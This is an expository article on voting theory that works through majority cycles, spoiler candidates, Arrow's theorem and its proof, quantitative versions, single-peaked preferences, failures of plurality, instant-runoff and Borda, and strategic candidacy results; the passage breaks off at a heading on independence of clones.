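A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the majorities form a cycle. One of them must still win. If A wins, removing B leaves A against C, and 60 voters prefer C. If B wins, removing C leaves B against A, and 65 prefer A. If C wins, removing A leaves C against B, and 75 prefer B.

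Therefore, no rule that follows the majority in two-candidate elections can satisfy contraction consistency. Holliday and Pacuit prove this for voting methods in general, using only a cycle like this one. Declaring a three-way tie does not help, because the condition applies to every joint winner, and each of the three would lose one of the two-candidate contests. Which candidate is the spoiler depends on the rule. Plurality and instant-runoff voting elect A, making B the spoiler. The Borda count elects B, with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85, making C the spoiler.

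A rule could avoid this by not following the majority when only two candidates stand, but it would have to give up at least one desirable property. Maskin cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only two-candidate rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, never hurts a candidate for gaining a vote, and lets one extra vote break a tie. Plurality, the runoff rules and the Borda count are all equivalent to majority rule when there are two candidates.

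A Condorcet winner still beats every remaining candidate after some rivals leave, so under a Condorcet rule, an election can have a spoiler only if it has no Condorcet winner.

### Arrow's theorem

The argument so far assumes majority rule between two candidates. Arrow's theorem assumes much less. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as standard, it concerns five conditions on a rule:

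- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible profile. With three voters and three candidates, there are 2,197 profiles if ballots may contain ties.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Pareto.** If every voter ranks x above y, the social ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.
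- **Arrow's IIA.**

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more candidates and a finite number of voters. With two candidates, majority rule satisfies them all. The theorem covers only rules that use ranked ballots and no randomness, so rules that use ratings or lotteries need separate treatment.

The proof starts with a rule that satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship and shows that it has a dictator. A group of voters is *decisive* for x over y if the social ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, regardless of how everyone else ranks them. By the Pareto condition, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive too.

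**A group that can decide one pair can decide every pair.** Suppose that in some profile every member of a group G ranks x above y, everyone else ranks y above x, and the social ranking puts x above y. The argument first uses IIA here, to conclude that the social ranking puts x above y in every profile where the voters divide over x and y this way, wherever they rank the other candidates.

We now consider a third candidate z and any profile in which every member of G ranks x above z. The other voters may rank x and z as they like. We move only y on each ballot, placing it between x and z for members of G and above both for everyone else.

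In the altered profile, the social ranking has x above y, because G's preference prevails on that pair, and y above z, because every voter ranks them that way. It must therefore have x above z. No voter has changed their order of x and z, so by IIA the social ranking also had x above z before y moved. This second use of IIA makes G decisive for x over z.

G is also decisive for z over y, by a symmetric argument in which members of G rank x between z and y and everyone else ranks x below both. So if G is decisive for x over y, it remains decisive when a third candidate replaces either one. A few such replacements show that G is decisive for every pair. For instance, if G is decisive for x over z, it is decisive for y over z, and therefore for y over x.

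**Decisive groups shrink.** In the earlier example of 100 voters, 65 prefer A to B, of whom 40 rank the candidates A B C and 25 rank them C A B. If those 65 are decisive, the social ranking must put A above B, and it must also place C somewhere.

If the social ranking puts C below A, it agrees with the 40, although the other 60 voters all prefer C to A. If it puts C level with A or higher, then C is above B, and the ranking agrees with the 25, although the other 75 all prefer B to C. Either way, one part of the decisive group prevails on one pair against everyone else. By IIA, used here for the third time, it would also prevail in any profile where voters divide the same way over that pair. That part is then decisive for every pair, by the spreading argument.

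The argument does not depend on the numbers 40 and 25. Dividing any decisive group of at least two voters in two, and assigning these three ballots to the two parts and the remaining voters, shows that one of the parts must be decisive by itself. Starting with the whole electorate and repeatedly dividing the decisive part eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

Under pairwise majority, the 65 voters are decisive, but neither the 40 nor the 25 are. This is possible only because the result is a cycle, so C cannot be placed in a ranking.

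### Why a compromise ranking fails

The Borda count ranks these candidates B, A, C, an order that appears on none of the 100 ballots. No rule that satisfies both IIA and the Pareto condition could produce this order from these ballots, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise. The following change to the ballots shows why.

| Number of voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A B C | A C B |
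| 35 | B C A | C B A |
| 25 | C A B | C A B |

No voter has changed their order of A and B, or of A and C. If the rule satisfies IIA, it must still rank B above A and A above C, and therefore B above C. But all 100 voters now rank C above B. The Borda count avoids this contradiction by violating IIA. It now ranks C first with 160 points, A second with 105 and B last with 35.

This is an example of a construction in *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio 2026), a short new proof of Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. Any voter whose ballot differs from the social ranking disagrees with it about at least one pair of candidates who are neighbours in that ranking. The voter can therefore rank its bottom candidate above its top one without changing the order of any neighbouring pair on their ballot. If no ballot matches the social ranking, all the voters can do this at once, and the result violates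 the Pareto condition.

The social ranking must therefore always match somebody's ballot exactly. Bonifacio then proves that it must be the same person's ballot every time. That step requires a finite electorate, because with infinitely many voters there need not be an individual dictator.

### Is IIA the hardest condition?

Maskin argues that IIA is the demanding condition because virtually every rule in use or under study meets Arrow's other conditions, and very few meet IIA. Plurality, for example, gives a result for every profile and has no dictator. It also respects unanimous preferences, except that it ties two candidates whom nobody ranks first, even if every voter prefers the same one. Maskin mentions this exception and sets it aside.

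Almost no existing voting rule satisfies IIA, but this partly depends on which rules people count. Maskin leaves out pairwise majority, which satisfies IIA, because it can produce cycles. Neither he nor the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes these cycles to IIA. Maskin classifies them as a failure of unrestricted domain, while the Encyclopedia treats them as a conflict with the combination of unrestricted domain and social ordering.

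A better test is to drop each of the other conditions in turn and see which rules become possible. Dropping non-dictatorship only adds dictatorships, which doesn't help. In 1972, the economist Robert Wilson showed that dropping the Pareto condition leaves only three kinds of rule. Either one voter's strict preferences always prevail, the social ranking always reverses one voter's strict preferences, or all the candidates tie regardless of the ballots. His theorem still requires that voters have some say over each pair of candidates, meaning that for any x and y, at least one set of ballots ranks x at least as high as y.

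Summaries of Wilson's theorem sometimes omit the requirement about each pair, but without it more rules satisfy independence. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) lists them all for ballots and social rankings without ties. Each rule divides the candidates into fixed tiers and always ranks the tiers in the same order. Within a tier of three or more, it copies or reverses one voter's ballot. Within a tier of two, it can use any method whose result depends on the votes.

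A club could, for instance, always rank two candidates who are members above two who are outsiders, and order each pair by majority vote. With an odd number of voters, this rule satisfies IIA, always produces a ranking and has no dictator. But an outsider could not win even if every voter preferred that outsider to both members.

Dropping the Pareto condition therefore gains very little, whereas dropping IIA allows the Borda count, plurality, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet rule that produces a ranking. IIA is the hardest condition in the sense that it is the one working rules violate. But the theorem proves only that the conditions conflict. Whether IIA is the right one to drop depends on whether society needs a ranking at all.

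### What happens without a full ranking

The economist James Buchanan argued in 1954 that Arrow had imposed a property of individual choice, consistency, on groups. A person with cyclic preferences may be confused, but a group has no single mind that needs to be consistent. In the second edition of his book, Arrow defended the requirement differently, arguing that the result of a collective choice should not depend on the route taken to it.

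The economist Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. Suppose a committee splits the candidates into smaller lists, picks a winner from each, and then chooses among those winners. With the 100 voters above, it could start with the lists {A, B} and {B, C}. A and B win these, and A wins the final vote. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C} instead, C and B win the lists and B wins the final vote, so whoever draws up the lists can decide the election.

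Plott found that transitive strict social preferences are enough to prevent this, even without a full ranking, in which ties would also have to be transitive. Amartya Sen had already shown in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. The unanimity rule, for example, satisfies the weaker requirement and those conditions if every pair on which voters disagree counts as a tie.

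The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows gives some group of voters, whom he called oligarchs, two powers. If all the oligarchs prefer x to y, society must rank x above y. If even one of them prefers y to x, society cannot rank x above y. Gibbard called this a *liberum veto* oligarchy, after the right of a single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If a rule treats all voters alike, everyone must be an oligarch, so one dissenter among 100 voters is enough to force a tie.

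A still weaker requirement, that strict social preferences never form a cycle, allows some more plausible rules. With three candidates, a rule could rank x above y when more than two thirds of the voters do, and otherwise leave them tied. Each voter can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the three cannot all have more than two-thirds support. This rule satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition, and it treats all voters and all candidates alike. Among the 100 voters, it ranks B above C by 75 to 25 and leaves the other two pairs tied, so A and B are both undefeated.

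But any third of the voters can now block a comparison. Four candidates would need a threshold of more than three quarters, five would need more than four fifths, and so on. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that such vetoes are unavoidable for any rule that satisfies IIA, treats candidates alike, never penalises extra support and never produces a strict cycle. If you divide the voters into as many groups as there are candidates, at least one group has a veto over every pair. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of five candidates and five equal groups. If the rule also treats voters alike, any fifth of the electorate has a veto.

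Raising the threshold as more candidates join also makes the rule violate variable-candidate IIA, even though it satisfies Arrow's version. For example, a lead of 70 votes to 30 is enough to rank x above y when there are three candidates, but not when there are four. Holliday and Pacuit prove that under the variable-candidate version, a rule that treats candidates alike, never penalises extra support and always leaves someone undefeated must give a single voter a veto, however few candidates are running. The two-thirds rule does not prevent spoilers either, because its threshold falls to a simple majority when only two candidates remain.

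Livson and Prokopenko (2025) go further in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proving that any rule meeting Arrow's other conditions will, for some profile, produce a cycle that includes all the candidates. They take this to mean that no information about the overall ranking survives. But their definition of a cycle allows ties as long as at least one step is strict. By that definition, the two-thirds rule's result for the 100 voters is a cycle (A ties with B, B is above C, and C ties with A), yet it still rules out C.

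Rules that don't have to produce a full ranking can satisfy IIA, but they leave many pairs undecided and give small groups a veto. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that keeping the full ranking and weakening IIA to ban only outright reversals of x and y still gives some voter a veto, if there are four or more candidates and the rule meets the Pareto condition. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that an acceptable rule has to relax both IIA and the full-ranking requirement.

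### Rules that rarely produce a cycle

If a rule for three candidates satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition and has no dictator, Arrow's theorem guarantees that at least one profile produces a cycle, but not that such a profile is likely to occur. Suppose that each of n voters independently picks one of the six strict rankings uniformly at random. Any given profile then has probability 6⁻ⁿ. With 100 voters, this is about one in 10⁷⁸, so a single bad profile would not matter in practice.

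*A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) led to a much stronger result. It gives a formula for the chance that the social preferences are consistent. The formula splits each pairwise decision into a part that depends on voters individually and parts that depend on combinations of voters. For a *balanced* rule, which ranks each candidate in a pair higher exactly half the time, the chance of consistency reaches 100% only if combinations play no part, which means that each pairwise decision must follow or reverse one voter's preference.

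By Kalai's theorem, a balanced rule for three candidates that satisfies IIA and rarely produces a cycle must nearly always agree with a dictatorship. Mossel extended this to any number of candidates and dropped the requirement of balance. He had to broaden the conclusion, because a rule can also avoid cycles by almost always putting the same candidate first. In his version, the rule must be close to one on his full list. For three or more candidates, every rule on that list sorts the candidates into fixed tiers, copies or reverses a voter's ballot, or does both. Keller (2010) then improved Mossel's bound in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*.

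| Result | Rules covered | If the chance of a cycle is | A degenerate rule gives a different result with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai | Balanced, three candidates | below ε | below Kε |
| Mossel | Any, k candidates | below exp(−C/ε²¹) | below k²ε |
| Keller | Any, k candidates | at most C(ε/k²)³ | at most ε |

All three results assume IIA and that each voter chooses a ranking independently, with every ranking equally likely. K and C are positive constants, and C differs between the last two rows. Neither depends on the number of voters, so adding voters cannot eliminate the problem.

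The bounds are not much use as estimates, however. When ε is 0.1, Mossel's theorem applies only if the chance of a cycle is below exp(−C × 10²¹). Keller's cubic bound is far better, and his examples show that it has the best possible form apart from logarithmic factors. But his proof relies on Mossel's for some cases, and he calls the resulting constant extremely low.

Direct calculations are more informative about particular rules. Pairwise majority, which satisfies IIA, produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 strict profiles with three voters and three candidates, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the figure approaches 8.8%. Mossel reports that among balanced IIA rules in which no voter has much influence, majority rule has the lowest chance of a cycle, as Kalai had conjectured. *On the probability of a rational outcome for generalized social welfare* proves that balanced rules that never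 penalise extra support produce a cycle at most a quarter of the time.

Most voting rules always produce a ranking but violate IIA. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes a test for these rules proposed by the computer scientist Noam Nisan. The test compares a rule's results on two random profiles in which each voter has the same order of A and B but the rest is drawn separately. If the social ranking of A and B rarely differs between the two, and the same is true of every other pair, the rule must be close to a degenerate one. The Borda count is not close to any degenerate rule, so its chance of violating IIA in this way stays above some fixed level however many people vote.

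These theorems depend heavily on the assumption about voters. Sana and colleagues point out that researchers widely consider uniformly random ballots highly unrealistic. Mossel's result also covers less even distributions, as long as voters are independent, every ranking is as likely as its reverse, and no ranking has zero probability. Real voters may violate all three conditions. For example, if the candidates stand along a political spectrum, some rankings may hardly ever occur.

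### When voters agree on a spectrum

Of the eleven voters, five rank the candidates A B C, four rank them C B A and two rank them B C A. With A on the left, B in the centre and C on the right, each voter has a favourite position and likes candidates less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black called such preferences **single-peaked**. Voters can disagree completely about who is best, as long as they all judge the candidates by the same left-to-right order.

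Black showed in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority always produces a ranking. With three candidates, no voter ranks the middle candidate, B, last. Anyone who ranks A above B must therefore rank C last, giving the order A, B, C. If a majority prefers A to B, that same majority prefers A to C, so there can be no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The same reasoning with A and C swapped rules out the reverse cycle.

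The top candidate is the favourite of the *median voter*, the middle voter when all are lined up from left to right by their favourite's position, with ties placed in some fixed order. Among the eleven voters, this is the sixth, whose favourite is B, and B beats both A and C. With any number of candidates, the median voter's favourite beats every rival. Against a rival to its right, it is preferred by the median voter and everyone to their left, who together are more than half the electorate. Against a rival to its left, it is preferred by the median voter and everyone to their right, who are also a majority.

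On these profiles, pairwise majority satisfies social ordering, the Pareto condition and IIA. It also satisfies non-dictatorship if the voters' positions can vary enough that no one is always the median. It gives up only unrestricted domain. It also has no spoilers, because preferences stay single-peaked when a candidate leaves, and the Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains. Other rules can still have spoilers on single-peaked profiles. The eleven ballots are single-peaked, yet plurality elects A and instant-runoff voting elects C, each with a spoiler.

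The 100 ballots are not single-peaked in any order of the three candidates, because each candidate is last on some ballots and so cannot be the middle one.

An even number of voters causes a smaller problem. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates C A B and another B C A, with the spectrum running B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but both voters put C above A, so the result is not a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a remedy by the economist Hervé Moulin, who added a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ballot. If the phantom ranks the candidates C B A, the majority ranking is also C B A. IIA still holds because the phantom's ballot is the same in every profile.

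How much this helps depends on how closely real voters fit the pattern. The political scientists David Miller, Christian List and John Dryzek have argued that discussion can help people see a choice along the same dimension, and List and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that it sometimes does. The majority ranking often survives a few ballots that don't fit the pattern, because they cannot overturn a comparison that one candidate wins by a wide margin.

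Still, an election law has to provide for every ballot a voter may legally cast. It could use the pairwise majority ranking when one exists and another method otherwise. With an odd number of voters and no ties on any ballot, such a rule can violate Arrow's IIA only if at least one of the two profiles being compared contains a majority cycle.

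## How ranked voting rules break the condition

When voters fall along a single political spectrum, pairwise majority produces a consistent ranking and has no spoilers. Even then, a losing candidate can change the winner under plurality, the runoff rules and the Borda count.

In both elections below, B stands between A and C, and 60 of the 100 voters prefer B to A. B also beats C easily, so B is the Condorcet winner in both. The elections differ only in the sizes of the last two groups.

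| Ranking | Voters in the first election | Voters in the second election |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 40 | 40 |
| C B A | 25 | 35 |
| B A C | 35 | 25 |

### Vote splitting under plurality

In the first election, plurality elects A with 40 votes to B's 35 and C's 25. Without C, the 25 C voters support B, who beats A by 60 to 40. C is therefore a spoiler, although C would lose to either rival by 75 votes to 25. Maskin uses the same numbers, with Donald Trump as A, John Kasich as B and Marco Rubio as C, in an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries.

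This is usually called *vote splitting*. A plurality ballot records support for only one candidate, so the C voters cannot express a preference between A and B. The 60 voters who prefer B to A divide their votes, while the 40 who prefer A do not. A majority that splits evenly between two candidates needs more than two thirds of the vote to beat a united minority, and one that splits evenly between three needs more than three quarters.

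The similar candidates can also be names rather than people. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 1969 vote on the name of a new Canadian city, in which "Thunder Bay" won against both "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead". A candidate can also split an opponent's vote on purpose. Tideman recalls winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend, according to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025).

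Both runoff rules elect B in the first election. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C and transfers C's 25 ballots to B, who beats A by 60 to 40, just as in an election without C. The candidate eliminated first under instant-runoff voting is never a spoiler, because removing that candidate from every ballot leaves the same ballots as if they had never stood.

### The order of elimination

In the second election, C has 35 first places and B has only 25, so instant-runoff voting eliminates B. B's ballots go to A, who beats C by 65 to 35. Without C, B would beat A by 60 to 40, so C is a spoiler again. A two-round runoff has the same result because A and C advance to the second round.

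Every voter ranks B first or second, but B is eliminated in the first round because that round counts only first choices. Critics of instant-runoff voting call this a *centre squeeze*, since it tends to hurt a candidate who stands between two larger camps.

The C voters end up with A, their last choice. Even with C in the race, B would have won if six of them had ranked B ahead of C. B would then have had 31 first places to C's 29, C would have been eliminated, and B would have beaten A by 60 to 40. Those six voters prefer B to A either way, yet the winner changes from A to B, so instant-runoff voting, like plurality, violates Arrow's IIA.

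When only three candidates run, the only possible spoiler under instant-runoff voting is the runner-up, who may also have the most first places. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit 2021) discusses an example, a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The candidates are a Republican R, a Democrat D and a Progressive P. Of the 100 voters, 37 rank them R D P, 29 rank them D P R and 34 rank them P D R. D is eliminated first, and P beats R by 63 to 37. Without R, D would have beaten P by 66 to 34, which R's supporters would have preferred.

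A two-round runoff has a further weakness when there are more than three candidates. It eliminates all but the top two at once, so similar candidates can split the first-round vote and all miss the second round.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 31 | A B B2 C |
| 29 | C B B2 A |
| 22 | B B2 A C |
| 18 | B2 B A C |

Here 40 voters put B or B2 first, but A and C advance with 31 and 29 votes, and A wins the second round by 71 to 29. If B2 had not stood, B would have led the first round with 40 votes and beaten A in the second by 69 to 31. Instant-runoff voting elects B whether or not B2 stands. It eliminates B2 and transfers B2's 18 ballots to B before eliminating anyone else.

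### Extra positions under the Borda count

Under the Borda count, a similar rival can help a candidate instead of hurting them. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. With only those two on the ballot, A wins by 60 points to 40. B's party then nominates B2, whom every voter ranks just below B. A first place is now worth two points and a second place one, so B beats A by 140 points to 120.

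| Number of voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A B B2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B B2 A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now wins by 140 points to 120, even though 60% of the voters rank A first. On the 40 ballots that favour B, B2 is between B and A, which increases B's lead from 1 point to 2 per ballot. On the other 60 ballots, B2 is last, so A's lead remains 1 point per ballot. B therefore gains 80 points on A from the 40 ballots and loses 60 on the rest.

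This tactic can overturn a majority of any size short of unanimity. Let p be the share of voters who prefer A, and suppose B's party adds k candidates, all of whom every voter ranks directly below B. B then leads A by k + 1 points on each ballot that favours B and trails by 1 point on each of the others, so B wins when

> (1 − p)(k + 1) > p.

One extra candidate is enough if 60% of voters prefer A, but it takes nine if 90% do. A's party can respond to B2 by adding A2, whom everyone ranks just below A, and A then wins by 220 points to 180. Each party therefore has a reason to nominate at least as many candidates as the other.

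Under plurality, B2 would make no difference, because nobody ranks B2 first. A similar candidate who attracts some first places takes votes from the candidate they resemble. Suppose A would beat B by 60 votes to 40, but A2 joins the race and 25 of A's supporters prefer A2. B then wins under plurality with 40 votes to A's 35 and A2's 25. If B's supporters rank A above A2, the Borda count gives A 135 points, A2 85 and B 80, so A still wins and A's lead over B grows from 20 points to 55.

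As with the Borda count, adding a losing candidate can change the result under any rule that awards points by position and gives more for second place than for last, as Pierczyński and Szufa (2024) show in *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*. They start with two voters who rank A and B in opposite orders, so that the candidates tie, and add B2 just below B on both ballots. A and B still have one first place each, but on the other ballot B is second while A is now last, so B wins.

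Berker and colleagues point out that if the candidate with the fewest last places wins, similar candidates benefit from splitting last places between them. In the contest between A and B, A has 40 last places and B has 60, so A wins. When B2 joins, it takes all 60 of B's last places, so B has none and wins.

### Condorcet rules fail only when there is a cycle

Every worked example above except the two-voter tie has a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet rule would elect that candidate with or without the spoiler, because a Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains after a loser is removed.

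Suppose a newcomer N joins a race whose Condorcet winner is W. If W beats N, W is still the Condorcet winner and is elected. Leaving ties aside, N can therefore unseat W only by beating W head to head. If N also beats everyone else, N is the new Condorcet winner and is elected, so N is not a spoiler. Otherwise, some candidate Y beats N, which creates a majority cycle: N beats W, W beats Y and Y beats N.

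More generally, any election with no Condorcet winner and no pairwise ties contains a cycle. Every candidate in such an election loses to someone, so we can always move from one candidate to another who beats them. Because the number of candidates is finite, this path must eventually return to a candidate it has already visited. Under a Condorcet rule, therefore, a spoiler can appear only in an election with a cycle or a pairwise tie.

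The proof covers only the winner, and the order of the losers can still change. For example, a rule could put the Condorcet winner first and order everyone else by the Borda count. If every voter ranks some candidate W above A and B, W wins whether or not B2 stands. But if 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, adding B2 just below B still moves B above A, into second place.

Pierczyński and Szufa describe a cycle in which the same candidate is a spoiler under almost every familiar rule. The candidates Adam and Alice belong to one party and Bob to the other.

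| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46 | Adam, Alice, Bob |
| 5 | Alice, Bob, Adam |
| 43 | Bob, Alice, Adam |
| 6 | Bob, Adam, Alice |

In head-to-head comparisons, Alice beats Bob 51 to 49, Bob beats Adam 54 to 46, and Adam beats Alice 52 to 48. Bob wins under plurality with 49 votes. He also wins under instant-runoff voting, 54 to 46 after Alice is eliminated, and under the Borda count, with 103 points to Alice's 99 and Adam's 98. Condorcet rules that break a cycle by ignoring its narrowest win also elect Bob, because they ignore Alice's win over him. Without Adam, Alice would have won under all of these rules. A primary would not have helped Alice and Adam's party, because Adam would have beaten Alice and then lost to Bob.

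Pierczyński and Szufa conclude that a voting rule should take account of which candidates are allies. Holliday and Pacuit, however, discuss an example with the same pattern of narrow and wider wins, and argue that the candidate in Bob's position should win because that candidate's only defeat is the narrowest of the three. This seems reasonable if the rule doesn't use information about parties. A majority prefers Adam to Alice, so his candidacy adds a reason not to elect her. C's candidacy in the plurality example adds no such reason against A or B, because C loses to both.

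### Deciding whether to run

Politicians can anticipate these effects. In the first of the two 100-voter elections, under plurality, C should withdraw if C prefers B to A, and A's supporters should hope that C stays in. Lang and colleagues write that the centrist François Bayrou withdrew from the 2017 French presidential election to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round. Under the Borda count, parties instead have an incentive to find extra candidates who cannot win.

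Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, asked whether any voting rule could remove such incentives. In their model, at least three potential candidates first decide whether to run, and a voting rule then chooses one winner from those who do. Voters can have any strict ranking of the potential candidates. The version of the theorem that bears most directly on spoilers makes these further assumptions:

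- The result depends only on how voters rank the candidates who are running.
- If every voter's favourite among those running is the same candidate, that candidate wins.
- Candidates rank themselves first, care only about who wins, and do not vote.

A rule is *candidate stable* if, whatever the voters' and candidates' preferences, no candidate would gain by withdrawing when all the other potential candidates are running. The theorem is that only a dictatorship can be candidate stable under these assumptions. As Ehlers and Weymark (2001) put it in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, a single voter decides every election in which all the potential candidates run, or all but one.

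The first assumption is much weaker than Arrow's IIA, because any rule satisfies it if officials count the ballots without the absent candidates. Candidate stability is the demanding condition, and in this setting it rules out every spoiler in the full field. Suppose Z loses, and Z's withdrawal would change the winner from X to Y. If Z prefers X, Z has no reason to withdraw. But the rule does not use Z's preferences, so the same change would happen if Z preferred Y, and then Z would withdraw. A rule is therefore stable for all possible preferences only if no loser's withdrawal ever changes the winner.

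The theorem strengthens the earlier argument from majority cycles by replacing the assumption of majority rule in two-candidate elections with the weaker assumption that a unanimous favourite wins.

In a fairly short proof, Ehlers and Weymark first show that if every voter ranks X above Y, then Y cannot win when all the candidates run. Suppose Y does win, and let Z be a third candidate. By stability, Y also wins without Z, and still does if every voter moves Z to the bottom of their ranking, because Z is not running. When Z returns, the winner must be Y or Z, since any other winner would also have to win without Z. So X still loses. Repeating this for every other candidate puts X at the top of every ballot without making X the winner, which contradicts the second assumption.

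They also show that this holds when one candidate is missing, which gives them a version of the Pareto condition. The existence of a dictator then follows from a theorem by David Grether and Charles Plott, a variant of Arrow's theorem that needs only the choices from large sets of candidates.

The 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* uses a committee of three to show that a candidate can gain by withdrawing whether or not the voters are sincere. The members rank the candidates A B C, B C A and C A B, so their majority preferences form a cycle. They vote on A against B, and then on the winner against C. If they vote sincerely, A beats B and then loses to C. A can do better by withdrawing if A prefers B to C, because B beats C. If the members think ahead, the first one votes for B in the first round because A would lose to C in the second. B then wins both rounds. C can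 do better by withdrawing if C prefers A to B, because A beats B when there is no second round.

The theorem guarantees only that some combination of preferences gives a candidate a reason to withdraw. It does not establish how common such combinations are. Under Condorcet rules, they require a cycle or a tie. Brill and Conitzer (2015), in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*, credit Dutta and colleagues with the observation that any Condorcet rule is candidate stable if voters' preferences always produce a Condorcet winner. Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2013), in *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy*, show that if there is a Condorcet winner among all the potential candidates, any field that includes that person is stable, even if several others coordinate their decisions to join or leave. The others cannot change the result, and the Condorcet winner has no reason to leave.

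Candidate stability also concerns only the case where everyone runs. A smaller field is stable if nobody in it wants to leave and nobody outside wants to join. With an odd number of voters and a fixed way of breaking ties, Lang and colleagues found that every Condorcet rule and the Borda count have a stable field when there are four potential candidates. Plurality and both runoff rules may have none. In a nine-voter example for the runoff rules, somebody wants to join or leave no matter who is running. With five potential candidates, the Borda count can also have no stable field. Copeland's rule has one for any number of potential candidates. One such field is the candidate who would win if everyone ran, plus everyone that candidate beats head to head.

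Allowing tied winners does little to avoid dictatorship. In *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, Eraslan and McLennan extend the theorem to rules that can return several winners and to voters who are indifferent between some candidates. Any such rule that meets a slightly stronger stability condition and a weak unanimity condition is a serial dictatorship, in which later voters matter only where those before them are indifferent.

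*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) notes that when candidates can vote, some rules that are not dictatorships are candidate stable and respect unanimity. In an example from the 1998 draft, the voters are the three candidates and one outsider. If only two candidates run, the outsider chooses between them. If all three run, the candidates vote in two rounds, thinking ahead, and the outsider chooses only the order of the votes. When two candidates share a second choice, that person beats both of them and wins, and neither could get a better result by withdrawing. Otherwise the candidates' preferences form a cycle, and the outsider can choose an order that elects the outsider's favourite. If a loser withdrew, the outsider would then choose the same winner. However, Ehlers and Weymark report that the impossibility returns, even when candidates vote, if the rule must also satisfy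 a monotonicity condition that many common rules meet.

The model's assumptions about candidates' motives also matter. It leaves out people who run to publicise a cause or to win a respectable share of the vote. It also lets candidates rank their rivals in any order, even placing an opponent above a close ally. Berker and colleagues prove that under certain rules, including instant-runoff voting, running is always a candidate's best choice if candidates' preferences about one another match the way voters group them into clones.

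## Weaker conditions and the ranked rules that come closest

Any rule that follows the majority in two-candidate elections will sometimes have a spoiler. Theorists have therefore proposed weaker conditions that protect the result from some losing candidates but not all. The rules that do best on these conditions are mostly Condorcet rules.

### Five ways to break a cycle

The five rules below need only the margins between candidates.

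- **Minimax** elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest.
- **Ranked pairs**, Tideman's rule, goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest. It locks in each result unless that would complete a cycle with results already locked in. The locked-in results form a ranking.
- **Schulze's rule**, or beat path, compares chains of wins. If x beats z and z beats y, that is a chain from x to y, and its strength is the smallest margin in it. The rule ranks x above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain back.
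- **Kemeny's rule** chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting every pair of candidates on every ballot. This is the ranking that overturns the smallest total of margins.
- **Split Cycle**, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed, finds the win with the smallest margin in every cycle and discards it. Each remaining win counts as a defeat, and every undefeated candidate is a winner.

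With three candidates and no tied margins, all five rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the smallest loss. In the earlier cycle of 100 voters (40 A B C, 35 B C A and 25 C A B), A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20, so A wins because its loss is the smallest.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023) give a good argument for this answer in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. They start from May's conditions for majority rule and add that extra voters who rank a candidate first should never make that candidate lose, along with a condition on spoilers and two technical ones. Any rule that meets all of these conditions for three candidates must choose from the minimax winners.

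The rules can elect different candidates when there are four in the race. Suppose that B beats A by 10 votes, C beats B by 12 and A beats C by 14. All five rules elect A. A fourth candidate, D, then joins the race, with the following results.

| Result | Margin |
|---|---|
| A beats D | 20 |
| B beats D | 18 |
| D beats C | 16 |
| A beats C | 14 |
| C beats B | 12 |
| B beats A | 10 |

A theorem that Debord proved in 1987 guarantees that some set of ballots produces these margins.

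| Rule | Deciding comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Worst losses are A 10, B 12, C 16, D 20 | A |
| Schulze | The chain from A through C to B has strength 12; the only chain from B to A has strength 10 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Locks in the four largest results, skips C over B, locks in B over A | B |
| Kemeny | The order B, A, D, C overturns a margin of 12; the best order with A first overturns 22 | B |
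| Split Cycle | Discards B over A and C over B | A and B |

Ranked pairs skips C's win over B because it has already locked in B over D and D over C. B has no other loss, so it finishes first. D's presence therefore makes A lose under both ranked pairs and Kemeny, although A beats D by the widest margin in the race.

### Independence of clones

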